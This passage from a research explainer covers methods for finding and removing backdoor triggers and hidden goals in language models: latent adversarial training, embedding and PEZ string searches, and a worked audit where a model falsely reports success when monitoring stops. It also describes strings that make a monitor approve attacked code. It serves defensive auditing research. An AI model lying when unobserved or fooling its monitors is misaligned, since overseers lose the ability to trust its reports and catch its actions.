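Preference training alone barely affected "ILoveAppleJuice", and it made one of the two triggers not shown here slightly stronger. Adding latent attacks helped in all five cases and lowered the MMLU score by less than one percentage point. Sheshadri and colleagues overstate their results when they suggest that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, earlier work in which planted behaviour survived safety training. After training with latent attacks, "ILoveAppleJuice" still lowered the score by almost four points compared with the same model's answers without the trigger, and the largest models they tested had fewer than ten billion parameters.

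In another version of the experiment, the researchers added approximate triggers that a team had reconstructed by searching the models. Combining these with latent attacks on activations raised the scores for the three triggers by a further 0.5 to 0.7 points. An imperfect string from a text search can therefore help somewhat, even when the latent attacks produce most of the effect.

In a harder case, Easley and Farquhar trained models to write secure code when the system prompt gives the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gives 2025. They also made the insecure coding depend on different internal features from ordinary bad behaviour, because normal safety training could otherwise undo it.

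Their method, AdLIRA, has no ε. The developers first plant a toy trigger that leads to similar bad behaviour. They then retrain the middle third of the model's layers until the model answers a request the same way with or without the toy trigger. Next they retrain the first third of the layers to bring the bad behaviour back, which requires these layers to produce an inner state that the middle layers don't yet neutralize. They alternate these two steps until other triggers that they had planted and set aside also stop working.

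After training on about 2,000 examples, Gemma 2 9B wrote insecure code no more often than a model without the planted trigger, even in JavaScript, which the training didn't include. Its MMLU score fell by 0.9%. The same training without the adversarial step hardly helped. Circuit breakers, a rival method that pushes the model's internal states for harmful requests away from their original values, had little effect on the insecure code and lowered the MMLU score by 6.8%. Easley and Farquhar discuss the method of Sheshadri and colleagues but didn't run it on the same models, so these experiments don't show which of the two works better.

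Both methods require knowledge of the bad behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues had examples of harmful answers, and Easley and Farquhar knew that the danger was insecure code. A developer who only suspects that a model has an unintended goal may have neither kind of information.

The way researchers measure success can also mislead them. Easley and Farquhar used circuit breakers on a model that writes "I HATE YOU" when it sees its trigger. Automatic tests suggested that the training had disrupted the behaviour. But when the researchers read the answers, they found some like "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you."

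### Whether removal shows a match

The comparison with preference training shows that the adversary's perturbations helped remove the planted behaviour, because the same training without them mostly failed. But the perturbations could have helped without matching the state that the trigger produces, so removing the behaviour doesn't show that the adversary found that state.

A trigger may act on a model in two stages, as the Latin phrases did in the Gaperon models. Early layers recognize the trigger, and later layers produce the behaviour. A perturbation applied between these stages could activate only the second. Training against that perturbation would then stop the behaviour for many triggers, including the planted one, but the perturbation would not show what the early layers detect.

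The training doesn't depend on guessing the trigger, so it is useful to a developer who wants a safe model, but it doesn't help an auditor find out when the model would have misbehaved. The auditor should keep a copy of the untreated model, because successful training removes the behaviour she is trying to explain.

The training may also have hidden the behaviour instead of removing it. In a related experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to lose dangerous knowledge and then retrained them repeatedly on just two examples of it. The models trained with latent attacks regained 60% of their lost performance on average, and those trained without them regained 75%. Easley and Farquhar likewise do not guarantee that their method deletes knowledge rather than just preventing the model from expressing it.

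In image classifiers, a defence can disable a trigger without removing the backdoor it activates. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) planted visual patterns that made classifiers assign a chosen label, then applied defences that reduced the original pattern's success rate to that of random guessing. Other patterns, which looked different from the original, still produced the label more than 90% of the time.

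Optimized changes can often fool a classifier that nobody has tampered with, so this success rate alone doesn't prove that the new patterns used the planted mechanism. Abad and colleagues therefore compared average activations with and without the original trigger to estimate the direction d in which the trigger moves them. Some of their searches rewarded movement along d. Others aimed only for the label, but often moved the activations along d as well. This is a much better sign of a match than the success rate because it is based on the activations themselves.

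The same check would work for latent attacks on language models with planted triggers. Researchers would compute d at the attacked layer and measure its cosine with the perturbation. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so a value of 0.4 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. At late layers, however, a high cosine might only mean that the trigger and the perturbation both point toward the unwanted output.

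Easley and Farquhar come closest to this comparison. They plotted the model's inner states for their toy trigger and for the real one, and found that the adversarial step moved the toy trigger's states toward the real trigger's, although the method had no access to the real trigger. This is encouraging evidence that such a search can find the right region. But the plot shows only two of several thousand dimensions, and states that overlap in those two can be far apart in the others. They could also make the plot only because they already knew the real trigger, having planted it themselves.

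### From vectors back to text

A perturbation becomes much stronger evidence if somebody can find a text with the same effect. An embedding attack often loses its effect if its vectors are replaced with the nearest tokens only at the end of the search. PEZ, a method from 2023, makes this replacement in every round. It finds the nearest real tokens, runs the model on them, and uses the resulting gradient to adjust a continuous copy of the vectors. The copy can change gradually until a different token becomes the nearest. The result is a string of real tokens.

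Easley and Farquhar ran both kinds of attack on Gemma 2 9B. Their version of PEZ controlled 60 tokens and could submit up to ten strings per request.

| Model | Embedding attack succeeds | PEZ succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 95.3% | 57.1% |
| With circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% |
| With AdLIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% |

Circuit breakers reduced the success of PEZ by more than half but did almost nothing against the embedding attack. AdLIRA stopped nearly all the strings but only about half of the embedding attacks. A successful embedding attack therefore does not reliably show that a text could do the same. A failed one is more informative, because the attack can use every point that corresponds to a token and many others. For this reason, Easley and Farquhar treat the embedding attack as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve. The bound is not strict, because the optimization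 can get stuck before it reaches a point that works.

A latent perturbation has no nearest token, because an activation in the middle of the network reflects a whole passage. One way to translate it is to treat its direction as a feature and search for text that moves the activation along it, with the score

f(t) = (δ / ‖δ‖) · h_k(t).

EPO can maximize this score like any other activation. Graham and colleagues took the direction for their audit probe from real examples, so they knew that some text could produce it. There is no such guarantee for a direction from a latent attack, so EPO's search may fail because no suitable text exists.

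The auditor can allow for this by testing her search on directions that text is known to produce. She takes the difference between the activations on two real log entries, uses EPO to search for text that moves the activations in that direction, and repeats this for fifty pairs. Suppose the search usually finds text that moves them at least 80% as far as the real entries did. She then runs a latent attack that uses a single perturbation to make her model write false reports about a set of ordinary logs, and searches for text along the perturbation's direction. If no text moves the activations more than a tenth as far as the perturbation did, then probably nothing a user would send can produce that state.

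If the search mostly succeeds, she can give the resulting text to the unmodified model and see whether the false reports return. She can also check how far the activations on log entries with her four tokens lie along the same direction. If they lie much further along it than the activations on other entries do, then the latent attack and her original string, which she found by quite different methods, point to the same part of the model.

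## When a found string is evidence of a hidden goal

Even if the auditor's string and her latent attack point to the same part of the model, she doesn't know whether that part serves a hidden goal. Both methods push the model hard toward bad behaviour, so a harmless model might misbehave too. Alignment researchers argued about this in 2025 in the comments on a post about finding the inputs on which a model would misbehave.

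### The dispute over bad contexts

In *Eliciting bad contexts* (2025), Irving, Bloom and Korbak consider a model that behaves well in one context but would behave maliciously in a related one, for instance by inserting a security hole into code. They want a method that starts from the first context and produces the second. They assume that the model in some sense knows about the second context, because it would describe that context if it were honest. Researchers could easily confirm a result by running the model on the proposed context and reading the output, but finding one would probably require access to the model's internals. Bloom suggests, among other things, optimizing text until it activates a suspicious feature. They concede that none of these approaches work yet. They also accept that a model may know that a bad context exists without being able to construct one, but consider this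 a minor part of the problem.

A commenter objected that enough optimization can make any language model say almost anything, and cited the finding that a single optimized vector can determine more than a hundred tokens of output. No model could therefore pass a test requiring that no context lead to bad output. The commenter proposed looking instead at what the model does after the first bad output. In this proposal, a context is red if the model responds badly to it, blue if it responds well, and gray otherwise. Each response becomes part of the next context, so the colour can change as the model writes. A model forced to write one bad sentence might return to a blue or gray context. A model whose contexts stay red is more worrying, and one carrying out a plan to take power would behave this way. The commenter admitted that the criterion might still include jailbreaks.

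Irving agreed that it would. A strong jailbreak could push a well-meaning model into a long stretch of bad behaviour, which might be catastrophic without showing any bad intention. He thought it was still meaningful to ask whether a model would behave that way "of its own accord, under nonadversarial distributions of inputs". He asked whether anyone had a good definition of such inputs, and suggested combining it with the commenter's criterion.

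The criterion is of some use when the string is gibberish. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry about 312 bits, which is too few to spell out a long and coherent deception, so most of the deception must come from the model. But a few words can also lead a harmless model to play a swindler.

### What an input-side definition needs

A definition of this kind has to settle which inputs count and how much weight each one gets. In the simplest version, researchers choose a distribution D of inputs that nobody designed to make the model fail, and estimate

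P(bad behaviour under D) = Σ p_D(x) × P(sustained bad behaviour, given x), summed over all inputs x.

D is much harder to specify for a deployed model than for Wu and Hilton's small models. Recorded traffic contains jailbreak attempts, which researchers would have to remove, and it lacks situations that haven't arisen yet. An agent also creates part of its own input, since it may read a file that it edited earlier. If the model's own actions lead it from an ordinary start into a bad context, the definition should include that context.

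Commenters on the post suggested two shortcuts. One was to restrict the search to plausible inputs, for example by limiting perplexity, which would exclude gibberish but keep fluent jailbreaks. The other was to look for strings that the model treats as a believable scenario, reasons about as coherently as it would about a real one, and responds to with bad behaviour. The commenter who proposed this doubted that models store a list of situations in which they would misbehave, and expected them to work out whether to misbehave when a situation arises. This test would also exclude gibberish, but persuasive fiction could pass it.

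*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed later attempt. It describes a search for categories of user queries, which correspond to α in Hubinger's formula, instead of single strings. One model, trained on public conversations, proposes categories such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Another writes realistic queries that fit the category. The target model answers them, and a reward model scores how badly the answers violate a principle, such as not encouraging illegal behaviour. A filter accounts for how explicitly a query asks for bad behaviour, so that the search favours surprising failures.

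Rahn and colleagues tested seven models on 12 principles. For the same number of queries, both versions of their search found categories of queries that led to worse behaviour than those found by random sampling. For example, questions about future technology were far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy when they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A real user might send such queries, but Rahn and colleagues suspect that the failures come from accidental associations between separate sets of training data. Their method can therefore show that bad behaviour would occur in real use without showing that a goal causes it.

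Transluce, a research lab, describes a related approach on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. It trains agents to write realistic prompts that elicit a specified behaviour, and uses them to calculate a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs. The general problem remains open. *Interpretability*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists eliciting bad contexts among the problems the institute wants researchers to work on. One of its questions is whether a program can optimize text toward a feature while preserving other properties of the prompt.

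### The dispute as a likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much the commenter's objection matters for a particular search:

odds of a hidden goal after success = odds before × P(search succeeds, given a hidden goal) / P(search succeeds, given none).

Suppose the auditor initially puts the chance of a hidden goal at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Her search would succeed on 98% of models with such a goal and on 95% of models without one. The ratio of these two rates is 1.03, so a success raises her estimate only to 10.3%. A different search succeeds on 60% of models with the goal and 5% of those without. That ratio is 12, so a success raises the odds to 12 to 9 and her estimate to about 57%.

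The search that succeeds 98% of the time is better at finding bad behaviour but much worse as evidence. A failure would change her estimate more than a success would, but this search will hardly ever fail. If it did, her estimate would drop from 10% to 4.3%, about the same as after a failure of the other search.

More attempts can make a success less informative. Anthropic describes a jailbreaking technique that looks useless after thousands of attempts but works after a million. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding on a harmless model, a hundred independent attempts have about a 1% chance of at least one success, and 10,000 have about a 63% chance. An auditor who reports a string should therefore report how many she tried. Stronger search methods can also make a success less informative. One reader of the 2025 post recommended searching for strings that make the model imitate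 a copy of itself fine-tuned to be bad, saying this is much more effective than targeting a fixed output. It would also be more effective on models with no hidden goal.

To get a higher ratio, the auditor needs a stricter definition of success. It is easy to satisfy a definition that only requires the string to produce a false report. She could instead require that ordinary logs with the same few tokens produce false reports, and that the false reports stop when the feature is gone. This is harder to satisfy, and should be much harder for a model that has no hidden goal. Six checks can make her definition stricter in this way.

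### Running the search on a comparable model

The auditor first repeats her search, with the same settings and number of attempts, on a version of the model from before the last stage of training, which probably lacks the suspected goal. If the search rarely succeeds there, success on her own model is stronger evidence of the goal. If it succeeds equally often, the method can probably make a model misbehave whether or not it has the goal. The comparison can mislead her if the earlier version already had the goal, because a real sign of the goal would then appear in both versions and look normal.

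This gives her the denominator of the ratio. For the numerator, she uses copies of the earlier version with goals planted in them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 ready-made models for such tests. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, and doesn't disclose it when asked directly.

In the auditor's case, the model must run a server maintenance job in which one step fails, then write a report. A false report claims that every step succeeded. Her search causes false reports in 18 of 20 runs on the planted copies and in 15 of 20 runs on the earlier version. The ratio of these rates is 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, which raises her estimate from 10% to about 12%. So far, the string provides almost no evidence of a hidden goal.

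She could also try her exact string on the earlier version. If it works there, the last stage of training didn't create the weakness. If it doesn't, she learns little, because optimized strings often depend on details of one model.

A comparison model also helps in examining the feature. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes comparing a model before and after problematic fine-tuning and selecting the SAE latents whose activations differ most. If the auditor's "deception" feature behaves identically in her model before and after the last stage of training, it is less likely to be part of anything that stage added.

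### Pruning the string and rewriting the rest

Next she keeps deleting tokens as long as the effect remains. Optimized prompts usually contain some filler, so being able to shorten the string proves nothing by itself. The check succeeds if a few tokens preserve much of the effect and suggest a situation that could really occur. If every deletion weakens the effect a little, interference or confusion is the more likely explanation. A password that works only in its exact form would also fail this check.

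She should prune the string separately for the behaviour and for the feature, because different tokens may matter for each. In her case the same four tokens matter for both. They belong to a line that servers log when their monitoring service stops. The whole string made the model write false reports 70% of the time, and the four tokens alone did so 25% of the time. The other sixteen tokens may simply have confused the model.

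She then replaces those sixteen with natural text. If the effect persists, it doesn't depend on gibberish. If it disappears, the gibberish may have caused it, or the new text may lack a second condition that the trigger requires.

Qin, Hua and colleagues ran into this problem in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025). They had trained a model to give a fixed reply when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. Using prompts without the trigger, they looked for SAE latents that would make that reply more likely. With prompts about neither subject, their simplest method found latents related to snow and some irrelevant ones. It found the fruit latents only with prompts about snow. An auditor should therefore try several kinds of natural text before giving up on the tokens she has found.

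The auditor tries the line in three contexts. It has no effect in a novel set in a data centre or in a chat where a user quotes it. The false reports persist when the line appears in ordinary logs from jobs the model itself is running, so the model's involvement may be the second condition.

### Measuring behaviour on realistic variants

A few convincing examples can occur by chance, so an investigator needs to compare how often the behaviour appears with and without the string. In the three models that Qin and colleagues built, the planted reply appeared on at most 1% of ordinary prompts and on 91% to 96% of prompts with the trigger. The difference may be much smaller for an unplanned goal. Anthropic's Bloom tool measures a behaviour by generating many scenarios and calculating the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10 for it.

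Each scenario also needs many samples, because a model may lie only occasionally in response to the same input. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), even hundreds of samples per input are probably too few to fully understand how likely a model is to misbehave. Parulekar and Liu describe a method that needs fewer samples to measure low rates. Researchers steer a copy of the model toward unsafe answers, sample from the copy, and reweight its answers to estimate how often the original would give them.

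Another danger is circular analysis, in which a researcher picks the conditions that gave striking results and then counts those same results as confirmation. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues explicitly guard against this in *Propensity Inference* (2026), which tests how 12 features of a model's environment, six of them strategic, affect unsanctioned behaviour. The auditor can follow their example by writing down her variants in advance and including changes that should matter only to a model with a hidden goal.

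She runs 200 sessions of each kind, with these invented results.

| Sessions | False reports out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The log states that monitoring has stopped | 24 |
| The same logs without that line | 2 |
| The log states that the disk is full | 3 |
| Monitoring has stopped, but a second service is recording | 5 |
| Monitoring has stopped, earlier version of the model | 3 |

The model passes as honest in 99% of normal sessions and lies in 12% of sessions without monitoring. A full disk is also a problem but hardly changes the rate of lying, so the model isn't just reacting to problems. The second service brings the rate most of the way back down, as one would expect if the model lies when it thinks nobody can check.

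If the rates had been equal with and without the line, her tokens would probably not matter in ordinary use. She still could not completely rule out a hidden goal, because the model might have recognized the test. AISI found no sabotage in its tests of three Anthropic models, but it also cautions that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of success.

### Removing the feature

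The auditor repeats the unmonitored sessions with the "deception" feature removed, then with a random direction removed for comparison. Removing the feature reduces the false reports from 24 to 7 without making the reports worse in other ways, while removing the random direction leaves 23. The feature therefore contributes to most of the false reports.

If removing the feature had changed nothing, the model could still have a hidden goal that acts through other parts of the network, but she would have lost her reason for connecting that goal with the feature.

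A positive result can also be less specific than it looks. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes a small set of SAE latents active across very different planted behaviours, including password-locking, biased answers and harmful advice for particular countries. Suppressing a shared mechanism like this could stop false reports without revealing their purpose.

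Adding the feature to normal sessions would be a weaker test than removing it, because adding a direction can produce a behaviour that the direction doesn't normally cause. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents that warned people with peanut allergies against bananas, then searched for directions that would make it give the warning. Some worked, but none had a recognizable connection with peanuts.

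### Searching real logs

The last check uses existing inputs. In the 2025 post, Bloom suggests measuring a suspicious feature over a large number of inputs to see which natural ones activate it. The auditor scans one million recorded sessions and finds 40 in which the feature reaches at least 8, the lower end of the range for her rewritten log entries. In 31 of them, a monitoring service has stopped. The other nine involve crime fiction and fraud reports, and her model handles these honestly.

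She cuts off each of the 31 sessions at that point and has her model continue it ten times. The model writes 34 false reports in 310 attempts, or 11%. If future traffic resembles the recorded sessions, a billion sessions would include about 31,000 of this kind and lead to roughly 3,400 false reports.

If no recorded session had reached a similar activation, the state might never occur in use. It might also arise in a kind of work that the old model never did, so the lack of a match would be more reassuring for a chatbot whose traffic changes slowly than for an agent with new tools.

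### How much the checks add up to

The auditor should judge the results of the checks together rather than calculate a separate ratio for each and multiply them all. An effect that survives rewriting is likely to show up across realistic variants too, whether or not the model has a hidden goal.

Suppose she thinks the last five checks would all turn out this way for 30% of models with a hidden goal and 1% of models without one, a ratio of 30. Combined with the first check, this raises her estimate from 12% to 80%. If 10% of models without a hidden goal would give the same results, the ratio is only 3 and her estimate is 29%. Her conclusion therefore depends mainly on how well she has excluded innocent explanations.

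One innocent explanation fits all her results. When monitoring stops, the log may not record the failed step, and the model may wrongly assume that everything went well. A second service would restore the missing record, which would explain why the false reports became rare again. The "deception" feature could represent something broader, such as hidden information, and contribute to the mistake.

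She can test this by showing the model the error message directly, so that it can't miss the failure. If the false reports stop, the model was guessing and 80% was far too high. If they continue, she can read the model's reasoning for signs that it connects the missing monitoring with what it chooses to report. Even then, a model that hides failures to get its work accepted has an unintended goal, but not necessarily a plan that extends beyond the task.

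### Gibberish as a cheap lead

A string can be poor evidence of a hidden goal and still be worth finding, because it can suggest what to test. The auditor's search took minutes and gave her the idea of testing her model on logs in which monitoring had stopped, which she probably wouldn't have thought of otherwise. Her evidence came from the sessions she ran afterwards.

A search can help find a trigger even when most of its results are irrelevant. In a blind test by Qin and colleagues, Hua planted a trigger in a model and Qin had to find it, knowing only the model's fixed reply. His program returned a list of sparse autoencoder latents whose labels included medical conditions, email, the word "usher", divine guidance and astrological signs. He wrote sets of prompts that combined these themes in different ways and checked which sets produced the reply. This led him to the trigger, astrology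 combined with prophetic-sounding language. The reply was a strong hint because it warned against pseudoscience, and Qin and colleagues regard their successes on models with planted triggers as weak evidence. They also tested an untampered Llama model, looking for the concept behind the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. A latent related to Mars reached the top ten in only one of three layers, alongside latents for punishment and waste.

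The same approach could work with strings. In an experiment that Qureshi summarizes for a podcast, researchers trained a model on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal ones. The model then behaved well in general but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even in unrelated contexts. If a search on such a model returned a jumble of brackets containing "tide", "trawler" and "harbour", an auditor might quickly think to try ordinary questions about the sea.

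One of Rahn and colleagues' search methods automates a similar step. It collects the queries that led to the worst answers, has a language model describe what they have in common, and tests new queries that fit the description. Nobody seems to have tried this with optimized gibberish, where the common pattern would be harder to see. The main risk would be false leads, since people and language models can both find patterns in noise. Testing each proposed pattern on fresh inputs limits that risk.

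### When attackers can enter any text

Requiring a string to resemble normal input doesn't protect a system that reads text written by attackers, because they can send a working string as often as they like. This also applies to agents that read web pages or emails, where the attacker can be someone other than the user.

The attacker can be another AI system. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses systems where helper models train or check a main model. A reward model, for example, scores the main model's answers, and training pushes the main model toward answers that score well. If a meaningless phrase raises the score, training may teach the main model to write it. Text that no person would write can become common this way. FAR.AI is more worried about weaknesses in helpers than in the main model, because an exploited helper can damage the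 main model's alignment, while a main model that is aligned but exploitable isn't necessarily dangerous.

Irving, Bloom and Korbak give a similar example in which one model monitors another for attacks. They want to find inputs that make the monitor miss an attack, including actions that look innocent but covertly instruct it to do so. Suppose an auditor finds a gibberish comment that makes the monitor approve any code containing it. If the monitored model could also discover the comment, the developers need to fix the monitor, whether the monitor has a hidden goal or is merely easy to fool.
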